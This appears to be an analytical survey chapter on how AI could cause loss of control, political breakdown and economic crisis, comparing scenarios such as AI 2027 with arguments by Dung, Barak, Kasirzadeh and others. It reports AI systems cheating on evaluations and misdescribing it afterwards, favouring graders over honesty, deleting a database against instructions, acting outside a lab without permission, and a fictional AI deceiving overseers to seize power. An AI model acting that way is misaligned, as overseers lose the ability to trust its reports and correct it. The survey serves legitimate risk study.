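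Extinction is a separate step from loss of control and, by the standard of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, needs its own argument. In *AI 2027*, the AI uses biological weapons, and a single sentence covers what happens to the survivors in bunkers and submarines. The scenario explains how people lose control in much more detail than why nobody survives.

### The same conclusion without a plot

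The philosopher Leonard Dung argued in 2024 for a similar conclusion without telling a story. The argument has five premises:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are able to build it, they will.
3. If they build it, at least one such system will be misaligned.
4. If so, at least one misaligned system will try to disempower humanity.
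5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

If all five are true, humanity will, this century, permanently lose the ability to decide its own future. Extinction is again a further claim. Dung thinks it is the most likely form of disempowerment, because a misaligned AI could use the resources that people need to live and would have little reason to spare people once it no longer needed their labour.

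The fifth premise is nearly true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried. Practical questions, such as whether people could cut the power, therefore belong to premise 1. Dung supports that premise by analogy with humans, who came to dominate other mammals through superior mental abilities, and by pointing to the speed at which AI can work and copy itself. Dung bases the date on trends in computing power, citing one estimate that the computation available for training the largest models will grow about ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100.

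For premise 2, Dung points to profit, military competition, and falling costs that would eventually let many groups build such systems. Governments have restrained nuclear weapons, but those take large, visible projects to build and contribute little to economic growth. The number of builders also matters to premise 3. If many companies and states can build an AI this powerful, each has to align it correctly on the first attempt, because a system that takes over can't be corrected afterwards.

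Premise 4 depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals could all have a reason to seek power, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. Dung considers the objection that human motives are messy and many people have no wish to rule, so an AI might have similar inhibitions. Dung replies that current training methods may produce systems with less messy motives than people have, because reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its behaviour, appears to fix the system's final goal.

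Dung also invites readers to put their own probabilities on the premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would arrive at about a 33% chance that all of them are true. This would be a minimum for the chance of losing control, since people could also lose control in other ways, for example if someone released a dangerous AI on purpose.

*AI 2027* describes one way Dung's conclusion could come true, so it must be less likely than the conclusion itself. Dung's argument does not depend on a race with China or a committee vote, and it covers the period to 2100. Showing that automated research would be slow would therefore weaken the *AI 2027* scenario but barely affect Dung's argument.

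The story does add an account of how people might respond to warnings. Dung concedes that a weaker AI's failed attempt to take power could frighten the world into stopping AI development, but answers that a clever system might wait until it was sure of winning. In *AI 2027*, warnings arrive anyway, and the committee overrules them for reasons that seem sensible at the time. The story also gives Agent-4 the kind of messy psychology that Dung treats as an objection to the argument, yet Agent-4 still seeks power. *AI 2027* stipulates this outcome, so it shows that the idea is coherent but leaves open whether a real system with mixed motives would behave that way.

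### From 130 works to 12 scenarios

Both Dung's argument and *AI 2027* appear on a graph in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The team reviewed 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies to find out how people describe a loss of control in concrete terms.

A passage counted as a scenario if it either narrated the events leading to an outcome or gave a detailed logical argument for how AI could cause it. The team kept the 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, which came from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a US Senate bill, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities. It then kept only the 12 that described the outcome well enough to estimate its economic cost, either from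 a published figure or with a rough calculation.

Four of the 12 end in human extinction. Two involve damage to critical infrastructure and two involve engineered pandemics. The others describe a large war, a cyberattack, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

Stix and colleagues use the results to define three degrees of severity:

| Degree | What happens | Scenarios among the 12 |
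|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, which people can contain fairly easily | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm on the largest scale, such as extinction | 4 |

The team puts the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold it adapted from an American national risk assessment. Real incidents so far fall below it. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's database after users had told it to change nothing. The team doesn't count such cases as loss of control, although it thinks some may be early warnings. The least costly of the 12 scenarios would cause about $30 billion in damage.

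The figure of 12 out of 130 is not a success rate, because some works contain several scenarios and others contain none. The drop from 40 to 12 is more informative. All 40 passages explained in some detail how AI could cause harm, but for 28 of them the team couldn't reasonably estimate how much harm would result. Writers on loss of control seem to be better at describing how it begins than at saying how many people it would hurt or how long it would last, both of which an emergency planner needs to know.

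The choice of measure also affected what the team found. The cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate, since everything is lost, and the team acknowledges that this may have distorted its results. It left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so the 12 barely cover slow political decline. The graph has separate axes for severity and persistence, but both use the same cost estimate, so it can't distinguish a short, devastating failure from a milder one that lasts for years.

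The *Playbook* also describes how control could be lost without hostile AI. Stix and colleagues argue that once AI systems have enough access and ability, an ordinary malfunction could set off a disaster even if researchers had solved alignment. They recommend giving each system only the access and permissions its task requires. A government could do this without knowing whether anything like Agent-4 is possible.

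### Evidence from 2026

Strict loss of control of the kind in *AI 2027* does depend on misalignment, and there is now considerable evidence of how models misbehave. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from tests in which models try to find hidden text by hacking within set limits. It counted any shortcut outside those limits as cheating. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, while Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus cheated in 9.1% of the same number of runs.

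When AISI asked the models afterwards about what they had done, they didn't consistently admit it, and they called it wrong less than half the time. They may have been concealing it, though AISI also suggests that some models may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, a developer can't rely on a model's own account of its behaviour.

Cheating didn't increase with capability. AISI attributes much of the difference between models to how companies trained them, according to The Decoder. This is mildly encouraging, since companies can change their training. CyberScoop adds that the problem could still get worse if newer models cheat at the same rate but more skillfully.

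If each of the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 did one such task and cheated as often as AISI found Claude 4.7 Opus did, there would be 27,300 cases of cheating. But these would be unconnected shortcuts, and the story depends on the copies working together towards a common aim.

A study by Apollo Research and OpenAI comes closer to the premise of hidden misalignment. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores what the model does. The model could learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which of the two it has learned.

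In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model was seeking reward from its grader by training two copies of it further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that wasn't seeking reward from the grader would not do what the grader rewards in both cases.

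The team used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the model's sensitivity to the grader also tended to rise during training, though more clearly in some tests than in others. Its response to other people's preferences changed comparatively little.

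This is good evidence that training can teach a model to please its grader against its developers' interests. It fits what *AI 2027* says about Agent-3, which does what looks good to its overseers. It is much weaker evidence for Agent-4, because the models tested were unfinished versions without safety training, and the late version was honest 91% of the time when it expected honesty to be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues also point out that their method can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. Only the second kind would have a reason to wait for an opportunity to act on that goal.

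The result also bears on Dung's fourth premise. If reinforcement learning simply fixed a model's final goal, as Dung suggests, the tendency to focus on the grader should have been as strong in the early version as in the late one, but it grew with training. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can also score well consistently without having any concept of reward. Training pushes models towards behaviour that scores well, but experiments are needed to find out what goal a model acquires in the process.

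### When models recognise a test

An experiment becomes less reliable if the model knows it is in one. Because of this problem, Højmark and colleagues chose to change the models' beliefs through training. If they had stated the grader's preference in the instructions, a capable model might have recognised a test and chosen the answer it thought the researchers wanted. They picked an example of GPT-5.5 doing this as an illustration and don't present it as typical.

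A model can recognise a test without understanding what it measures. Forkast reports on an Apollo test of whether GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately underperform. In about 70% of the samples in which the model tried to work out the test's purpose, it was completely wrong. Agent-4 knows exactly how to look good to its supervisor, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol showed something like the same motive but little of the skill.

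Test awareness makes good results less reassuring, because the model may behave differently outside the test. It can also make bad results misleading, because a model that breaks rules in what it treats as an artificial exercise may not break them with a real customer. Test awareness therefore increases uncertainty about hidden misalignment and gives researchers a reason to study models in ordinary use as well as in tests.

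### Is present misalignment bounded?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist affiliated with Harvard and OpenAI, accepts that current models cheat, lie and disobey, but doesn't think they resemble Agent-4. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) calls their failures "bounded misalignment". A model that fails at a task usually does something related to it. It might follow an instruction literally and miss the point, or break an obvious rule in order to finish. It doesn't pretend to work while secretly pursuing an unrelated plan.

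If this is right, companies can use AI to watch AI. Suppose one model writes software and another checks the first for cheating. Both may make mistakes, but they share no goal that would lead the checker to cover for the writer. Adding more checks then catches more failures, and the checker can be at least as capable as the model it watches. In *AI 2027*, supervision fails because weaker models have to watch a stronger one, and later because Agent-4 and Agent-5 are on the same side.

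Barak supports the claim with what capable models have already done. An OpenAI model refuted a geometry conjecture that had stood for 80 years, with reasoning so long that a summary ran to 125 pages. Such a model can clearly carry out a long plan, yet in Barak's view models of this kind have not pursued plans of their own. It is reasonable to infer that long-range planning doesn't automatically lead to scheming, but this doesn't show that more training won't.

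One of the two replies Barak considers is that scheming could emerge at a higher level of ability. Barak agrees that nobody can rule this out, and doesn't claim to have justified the view that present misalignment is mostly bounded, or even to have defined the term precisely. Højmark and colleagues give the reply some support, since they found that a tendency to side with the grader against developers grew within a single training run. Their model from late in training still fits Barak's description, because it broke its promise in order to finish its task. But a tendency to please graders carries over between tasks, so it resembles a general aim more than an ordinary misunderstanding does. Højmark and colleagues warn that its effects could be worst where oversight is weak or absent.

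The other reply is that models are already scheming and are too good at it for anyone to notice. No observation could count against the strongest form of this claim, so it is a poor guide to action. A more modest version is testable. If the ability to scheme grows gradually, models that scheme badly should appear before models that scheme well, and researchers should catch some of them. Barak therefore wants companies to monitor models throughout training, while any such tendency is still easy to see. They could, for example, compare early and late versions of o3.

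Barak thinks that even bounded misalignment is dangerous, because models that cut corners could do great harm in important jobs, including developing the next model. Small errors could then accumulate as AI does more of the research, even without a secret plot. Misalignment would grow if each generation passed on slightly more than it received, and shrink if it passed on slightly less. Barak doubts that it would stay exactly level and is optimistic that companies can make it shrink with enough effort and investment.

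Barak finds *AI 2027* more realistic than stories in which a single AI suddenly becomes all-powerful, but he thinks it is less likely than it once seemed and expects warning signs if the world is heading that way. *AI 2027* also includes warning signs. Agent-4 is caught, and its overseers have the evidence when they vote to continue.

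## Political breakdown: seizure of power, slow erosion and compound crises

A government can fail its citizens even when AI does exactly what its users ask. A small group may use AI to seize the state, citizens may slowly lose control over it, or several smaller crises may overwhelm it at once. A misaligned AI could make any of these failures worse. Parts of the state may keep working. After a successful coup, for example, the tax office and the army might work better than before, while the courts, elections and parliaments no longer restrain the ruler.

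### A coup without accomplices

Taking over a state illegally usually requires help from thousands of people. Soldiers have to obey, clerks have to process the orders, and most of them have to keep quiet. In August 1991, the coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove the need for such cooperation, even in established democracies, because a leader could have machines do the work instead.

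They describe three ways AI could enable a seizure of power. A president or general could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that one person. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into military robots, which would pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them. Or a few people with exclusive access to the most capable AI could use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until they could take over. Only the secret loyalty requires deceiving the state. A government could order openly loyal systems as official policy and justify them on grounds of efficiency.

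In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Barak describes a scenario in which the Internal Revenue Service, the US federal tax agency, replaces its staff with AI agents. The agency's leaders then order large-scale audits of their political enemies, and the agents neither leak nor resign. Even a well-aligned agent may not recognise the abuse, because it sees only a taxpayer's file and an instruction, whereas a human auditor who follows the news may notice that everyone on the list belongs to the opposition. The scenario requires neither robots nor exceptional intelligence, and Barak thinks current models can already do much of the staff's work, or nearly can.

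Authoritarian governments have had to devote considerable resources to keeping people obedient. In East Germany, the secret police, the Stasi, had a full-time staff and also used about one person in a hundred as an informant. The Soviet KGB went through several purges to keep its own people loyal. AI could make both mass informing and such purges unnecessary.

Human refusal is a strong safeguard partly because people decide separately. Suppose 1,000 officials receive an illegal order and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one model replace them and all respond identically, there is only one 1% chance of exposure, so the chance of secrecy is 99%. Real officials are less independent than this because fear affects them all, which is how dictatorships keep secrets.

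The same arithmetic applies to technical safeguards. OpenAI's contract with the US Department of War rules out domestic mass surveillance, and Barak, who is affiliated with the company, argues that its safeguards needn't be perfect to prevent surveillance on that scale. He is right if the safeguards fail at random, because a large surveillance programme would then trigger them many times. But if one way of wording the request gets past the safeguards, it may get past them every time.

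There is some evidence that governments want to take the first step, automation. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team under Elon Musk, ran sensitive US government data through AI to look for savings. *AI and Civil Service Purges* cites an official who told the Washington Post that the team's ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines". This is one official's account of the team's aim, and it concerns staff numbers more than loyalty.

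A dispute at the real IRS better shows what human officials contribute. In April 2025 the agency agreed to share taxpayers' data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The acting commissioner, Melanie Krause, resigned over the agreement, according to *What's Going on at the IRS?*. She was the third commissioner to leave since January. The agreement remained in place after her resignation, and the Center for Taxpayer Rights, an advocacy group, sued. In January 2026 the Treasury identified problems with the disclosures and notified the Department of Homeland Security the same day, but an ICE official already had data that Techdirt describes as illegally disclosed.

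This was a dispute over data sharing, not a coup, but it suggests that Barak's example puts a little too much weight on refusal. A resignation at the top did not stop the policy, but outsiders learned from it that something was wrong, and they could go to court. If AI agents ran the IRS, the courts would still exist, but a group like the Center for Taxpayer Rights might never learn that it had a case.

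Courts and legislatures would also have to act in time. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak points out that both have been slower than the executive to adopt AI, so they may be unable to check a president whose administration works at machine speed. Partisanship also accounts for some of the delay. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Anthropic Deadlock Demands Thorough Checks on AI Use* observes that calls to limit the government's use of AI came largely from Republican lawmakers under President Biden and now come from Democrats. A president whose party controls Congress can therefore expect less scrutiny.

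The final step, in which force keeps the new rulers in place, is conjecture. An AI tax agency could ruin opponents, but a president who had lost an election would still need armed people to stay in office. No country has automated its army enough to make its soldiers' refusal irrelevant. There is strong historical evidence for the premise that coups need cooperation, so the main things to watch are how much of that cooperation governments replace with machines and who can command those machines.

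### When the state no longer needs its people

Political institutions can also erode slowly without anyone plotting to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their people partly because they need them. Voting puts visible pressure on governments, but this dependence may matter more. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers and police who will obey, and a public that mostly follows the law without being forced. Governments expanded schooling and political rights partly to get skilled workers and motivated armies. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the security services, and takes a risk by mistreating the population they come from.

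AI could weaken each of these ties. Labour has received about 60% of US national output for over a century. If AI does most of the work, that income goes to whoever owns the AI, and the government has to tax them instead. Educating people or keeping them content then brings in less tax revenue. Meanwhile, the state automates its police and armed forces because rival states are doing so, and because machines don't build power bases or question orders. AI also lets it predict protests and break them up early. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones.

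Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In "relative" disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than ever, with less crime and better public services, but have little influence over the state. In "absolute" disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or they live under a state that treats them as a security risk. Only the second would look like a collapse to the people living through it, but Kulveit and colleagues consider either one an existential catastrophe if it is permanent.

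*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Because there is no single culprit to stop, it concludes that much of the protection has to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues warn that meeting those needs could make the political problem worse. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they come to depend on the state for money, while the state no longer depends on them for it.

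The best historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens because they need little tax from them. They show that taxation does help make governments representative, but that other things matter too. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil states still need human police officers and clerks, so they can't show what happens when a government needs neither its people's money nor their labour, a situation that has no precedent.

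Some current uses of AI aim instead to involve citizens more in politics. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes the Scottish Parliament paying for software to help more citizens take part in policymaking, and a Japanese party, Team Mirai, building AI tools to engage with voters. These projects could make politicians better at listening, but they don't replace the incentive to listen that Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to lose.

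### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička's August 2026 critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this slide into powerlessness extend today's trends in a straight line and show the public as passive. In Jedlička's reading, the feedback loops in these scenarios only reinforce the danger, whereas in history people have resisted new technologies and changed their course.

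Jedlička describes five kinds of social mechanism that could split the path or reverse it. People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to. They organise, as the Luddites did when they smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they demanded rules on AI in 2023. Early choices can also become hard to undo. Britain settled a costly dispute over the width of its railway tracks by law in 1846, and early rules about AI could be just as lasting. Countries differ, so the European Union, with its stronger labour protections, may absorb a shock that causes a crisis in the United States. Finally, people who feel a freedom slipping away often fight to get it back, though others may grow attached to AI companions and take their side.

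Jedlička uses these mechanisms to derive the idea of a "social singularity", a political break caused by the expectation of transformative AI. This break could come before the technology does, and might even prevent it.

The critique holds against the idea of a single smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues say the loss would be "global and permanent", which requires every major country to reach the same outcome despite different laws, economies and politics. They point to competition, since states that keep people in charge may fall behind those that don't. Competition is a reason to expect pressure everywhere, but countries have often accepted some economic cost to keep an institution they valued. A scenario writer should explain why no major country would do so here.

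This criticism is less successful against the underlying mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, and whether the state could rein in the economy. Their answer, which may be wrong, is that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both the government and public opinion.

Jedlička's examples also depend on leverage that AI may take away. The writers' strike put pressure on studios because the studios needed writers. The Luddites had less to bargain with, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Resistance could redirect the whole process if it comes while employers and armies still need people, but it might achieve very little a generation later. The highly skilled workers whom AI now threatens may be better at organising than the Luddites were, which is a reason to expect them to act early,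 though they could still lose.

Jedlička acknowledges that the paper doesn't specify when each mechanism would prevail, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them. A failed revolt could even strengthen the existing order for decades. The critique makes a uniform, uncontested decline much less believable, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are safer.

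### Crises that make one another worse

Some collapse scenarios have no dominant cause. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a risk "decisive" if one abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligence, could end humanity or permanently cripple it. A risk is "accumulative" if smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The trigger may be a fairly modest one that a healthier society would have survived.

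Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, mass unemployment has set in and the world economy has split into rival blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

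One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The least supported part of the argument is the step from worldwide disorder to irreversible collapse. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but it gives little support to the idea that collapse would be permanent, because the same connected economies recovered.

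Jedlička accuses Kasirzadeh, too, of leaving out feedback that would slow the decline. This criticism holds for the plot of the 2040 story, which has hardly any successful corrections. It is not quite fair to Kasirzadeh's broader account, because the diagram of accumulative risk is a zigzag that allows for local recoveries, and Kasirzadeh asks in a note how to tell when corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage.

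*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives a more exact account of how crises combine. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone. Under this model, AI will cause several distinct harms, these will make one another much worse, and the result will be an existential catastrophe.

The second claim can follow from simple limits on capacity. Suppose a government has 100 crisis specialists. A cyberattack on hospitals would need 70 of them, and a bank panic 60. The government can handle either crisis alone and keep the harm small. If both happen in the same week, it is 30 specialists short, and some of the damage goes unrepaired even though neither crisis is bigger than it would have been alone.

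Bales identifies four ways in which harms from AI could reduce a society's ability to respond:

- Inequality and unemployment breed conflict, including among people who expected to join the elite and couldn't.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience, as COVID-19 did in Britain's health service.
- Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities feel less of the damage, so they have less reason to use their influence to repair it.
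- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

The pandemic makes the point about exhaustion convincing, and scholars of past societies have documented links between inequality and instability. It is still conjecture, however, that AI would produce all four effects in the same place at the same time. Bales deliberately leaves out interactions that help, such as a dramatic accident that leads to strict regulation and so prevents other harms. That is a sensible way to examine how things could go badly wrong, but readers can't use the model to judge whether harms from AI would, on balance, make one another worse.

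The third claim is the most speculative, as Bales acknowledges. A weakened society could fall under the control of a few people, hand over its decisions to AI piece by piece, or fail to resist an AI takeover it would otherwise have stopped. So a compound crisis may end in a seizure of power or in gradual disempowerment, and a planner who treats these as separate threats could miss how one leads to another.

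Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research imagines a much faster build-up in *Catastrophe through Chaos*, a personal essay from early 2025. At least three companies are within six months of one another in the race to superintelligence. AI systems work well enough that everyone keeps using them, although they sometimes deceive their users. Governments have passed no major safety law and have no emergency plan, and it is unclear whether the military or the companies are in charge. Within six months to three years, the dangers of war, engineered pandemics, corporate or national power grabs and rogue AI all become acute at once. Hobbhahn calls this a powder keg. The people involved all act understandably, given their incentives and the time pressure, and each blames someone else.

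This is Hobbhahn's median picture of how a catastrophe would happen, not of the future in general. Kasirzadeh's account, in which society weakens over decades, leaves time to measure the damage and repair it, but if every danger peaks within a year or two, as in Hobbhahn's scenario, governments have to rely on whatever they prepared beforehand. Hobbhahn finds the scenario unsatisfying because it doesn't show which danger to work on first.

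### The "hot mess", link by link

Barak also expects that if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, the cause will probably be a combination of factors, which *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* calls a "hot mess". The essay compares this to the First World War, which no country intended to become a four-year global conflict. It then sketches one way such a mess could develop, though some steps have much more evidence behind them than others.

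| What happens | What supports it |
|---|---|
| People blame AI, fairly or not, for large job losses and turn against it | Hostility to AI and organised protests already exist; job losses on this scale are conjecture |
| Opposition slows the building of data centres, and computing power runs short | Conjecture |
| Companies keep scarce computing power for their most lucrative clients | Ordinary commercial behaviour |
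| Terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack | Terrorism has many precedents; AI's part in such an attack is conjecture |
| The US government panics and bars the public from all new models | Governments imposed drastic restrictions quickly during COVID-19 |
| Only AI companies and security agencies use the best models, and rumours spread after one acts outside the laboratory without permission | The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI technology was an incident of this kind; the restricted setting is conjecture |
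| China stops releasing open models and starts a secret programme | Conjecture |
| Each side races ahead for fear of the other | The race to build the hydrogen bomb |
| One side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first | Conjecture |

The Cold War comparison supports the essay's account of the race better than its account of how the race ends. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949 and did not use that advantage to attack the Soviet Union. Barak would need to explain why an AI lead would be more tempting to use. One possibility, which the essay mentions separately, is that nuclear powers might fear that AI-based defences would make their weapons useless, and act before that happened.

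Public anger has different effects in different scenarios. Jedlička sees a backlash as one of the forces that could turn society away from disempowerment. In Barak's sketch, it contributes to a shortage of computing power, which widens inequality. Both outcomes are possible, and which one occurs probably depends on whether governments have a considered policy ready when the public becomes angry. Hobbhahn assumes that the public has almost no influence over AI. If that is wrong, a scenario like Hobbhahn's could become either safer or more chaotic.

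The story could most easily go differently when the government decides to restrict new models. Officials might limit only the capability the terrorists used, or let outside researchers keep their access. The secrecy, the rumours and China's response all follow from a broad ban the government meant as a safety measure.

### Remedies that work against each other

Keeping powerful models from the public makes them harder for terrorists to use. It also gives a few companies and security agencies exclusive access to the most capable AI, which Davidson and colleagues describe as a path to a coup. Wide release gives journalists, rival companies and opposition parties the same tools as the government, but attackers get them too. Barak calls this a conflict between control and distribution and expects neither extreme to work.

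The right balance between wide access and restriction depends on the threat. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the long run. Cheap programming makes it affordable to fix old bugs, and a small hospital could use AI to monitor its network day and night, so wide access is part of the defence. It is less clear who gains with biological weapons. Limits on what models will answer can allow time to improve the detection of new diseases and to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but these limits won't work indefinitely because openly available models keep improving.

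OpenAI benefits from wide deployment, which is a reason for some caution about Barak's preference for it. But Davidson and colleagues also recommend sharing the most advanced systems among several parties, and advise governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. If an army's drones and its communications depend on different companies, one secretly disloyal model is less likely to be enough for a coup.

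Kasirzadeh proposes matching the remedy to the type of risk. Decisive risks call for central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Accumulative risks need many separate bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. A government could do both, overseeing the most advanced systems centrally and monitoring everything else through separate bodies. This division is sensible, but the central authority would hold the kind of power that makes a seizure possible, so it would need watching too. Barak notes that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty entrenched the advantage of the countries that had already tested weapons, and that a pause in AI development could do the same for today's leading companies.

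Another proposed safeguard is to train AI systems to recognise a power grab and refuse to take part. Barak thinks this is bound to fail as a main defence, because the models will often lack the context to judge and armed forces will press for systems that refuse less. Barak also doesn't want AI to have the independence this would require, and rejects the idea of an "AI Snowden" that leaks classified files when it decides the public should know. That objection is stronger against leaking than against refusing, because a model needs much less independence to turn down a plainly illegal order than to choose which secrets to publish. Davidson and colleagues ask AI developers to set and enforce rules against using AI to seize power.

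Barak would rather use AI to watch the government. A model that follows narrow rules and has no existence outside its task would be a poor whistleblower but could be a good auditor. Its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so it could read secret files that no outside human may see. Officials also couldn't hide wrongdoing from it in masses of paperwork. For this to work, courts, legislatures and the press need access to strong models of their own.

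This eases the conflict between control and distribution, because a state could tightly restrict access to models for dangerous work while widening access to models for inspecting the government. In the AI-run tax agency, each agent sees only one file. An auditor that answered to a court could compare all of a year's audits and find that most of the targets had donated to the same party, though the court would still have to make the agency hand over the files.

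## Economic failure: the spiral of job loss and falling demand

A government can fail by running out of money even if it keeps its courts and elections. Income and payroll taxes bring in most of the US government's revenue, so if AI took over well-paid work, revenue would fall just as more people needed support. In Citrini's memo, a discount on office software starts a chain of events that leads to this shortfall.

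### From cheap software to missing taxes

Citrini Research imagines that AI coding tools become good enough in late 2025 for companies to build software they used to rent. One corporate buyer threatens to do so and gets 30% off a contract. Software suppliers also lose money because they charge for each user and their customers are laying people off. A customer that cuts 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. The suppliers then lay off their own workers and spend the savings on AI.

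In early 2027, consumers' AI agents start comparing every price and cancelling forgotten subscriptions. Travel sites, insurers, estate agents and card companies had all profited from customers who didn't shop around, and their margins shrink too. Laid-off office workers take worse jobs. In the memo's example, a product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and so many people make similar moves that pay falls for those already in such jobs. Well-paid people have savings, so their spending holds up for two or three quarters before it drops. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

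The memo estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending, such as holidays and restaurant meals, by 3–4%. But by its own figures, white-collar workers account for about 75% of this spending, so if 2% of them stopped it entirely, the total would fall by only 1.5%. The rest has to come from job losses being concentrated among the highest earners, and from people who still have jobs but spend less because they are afraid of losing them. The memo describes both, but the effect of fear on spending is much harder to predict than the effect of a lost salary.

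The damage spreads to the financial system through private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. Funds had lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing. In September 2027 the customer-service company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. Life insurers have used people's annuity savings to buy many loans of this kind. Regulators demand that the insurers hold more capital, the insurers struggle to raise it, and the markets crash in November.

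Job losses next threaten the mortgage market. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders assume that borrowers will keep earning roughly what they earned when they signed. By June 2028 in the scenario, house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year and more borrowers are behind on their payments, though far fewer than in 2008. There is no full mortgage crisis yet, but Citrini Research fears one could come later that year, which would deepen the fall in share prices from 38% to about 57%.

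Federal revenue in early 2028 is 12% below official projections. Unemployment reaches 10.2% in June, while politicians are still arguing about how to support people who lost their jobs to AI. Lenders start to worry about states that depend on income tax. The memo says this is "not the same as collapse". That is true of the federal government, which can still borrow and pay its bills. The private credit market comes closer to institutional collapse, because for a time nobody can work out who bears its losses.

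### How the loop grows

When workers lose a dollar of pay, they spend less, which leads to further layoffs and the loss of another r dollars in pay. The size of a displacement spiral depends mainly on r. If AI initially costs workers $100 in pay, the total loss is 100 + 100r + 100r² and so on, which adds up to 100/(1 − r) as long as r is below 1. The total is $200 at r = 0.5 and $1,000 at r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, each round of losses is at least as large as the one before, and the total has no limit.

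If households cut their spending by 85 cents for each dollar of pay they lose, and firms cut pay by 60 cents for each dollar of sales they lose, r is 0.85 × 0.6, or 0.51, and the original $100 grows to about $204. Unemployment benefits that replaced 40% of lost pay would lower r to about 0.31 and the total to about $144.

For r to reach 1 in this example without benefits, firms would have to cut payroll by about $1.18 for every dollar of lost sales. Few firms could do this in an ordinary recession, because they need workers to make what they still sell. AI could make it possible, since a firm with falling sales might automate jobs it would otherwise have kept. The memo's best idea is that the companies AI threatens most become its fastest adopters, because they can't risk waiting. Even so, r would have to fall eventually, since a firm can dismiss each worker only once.

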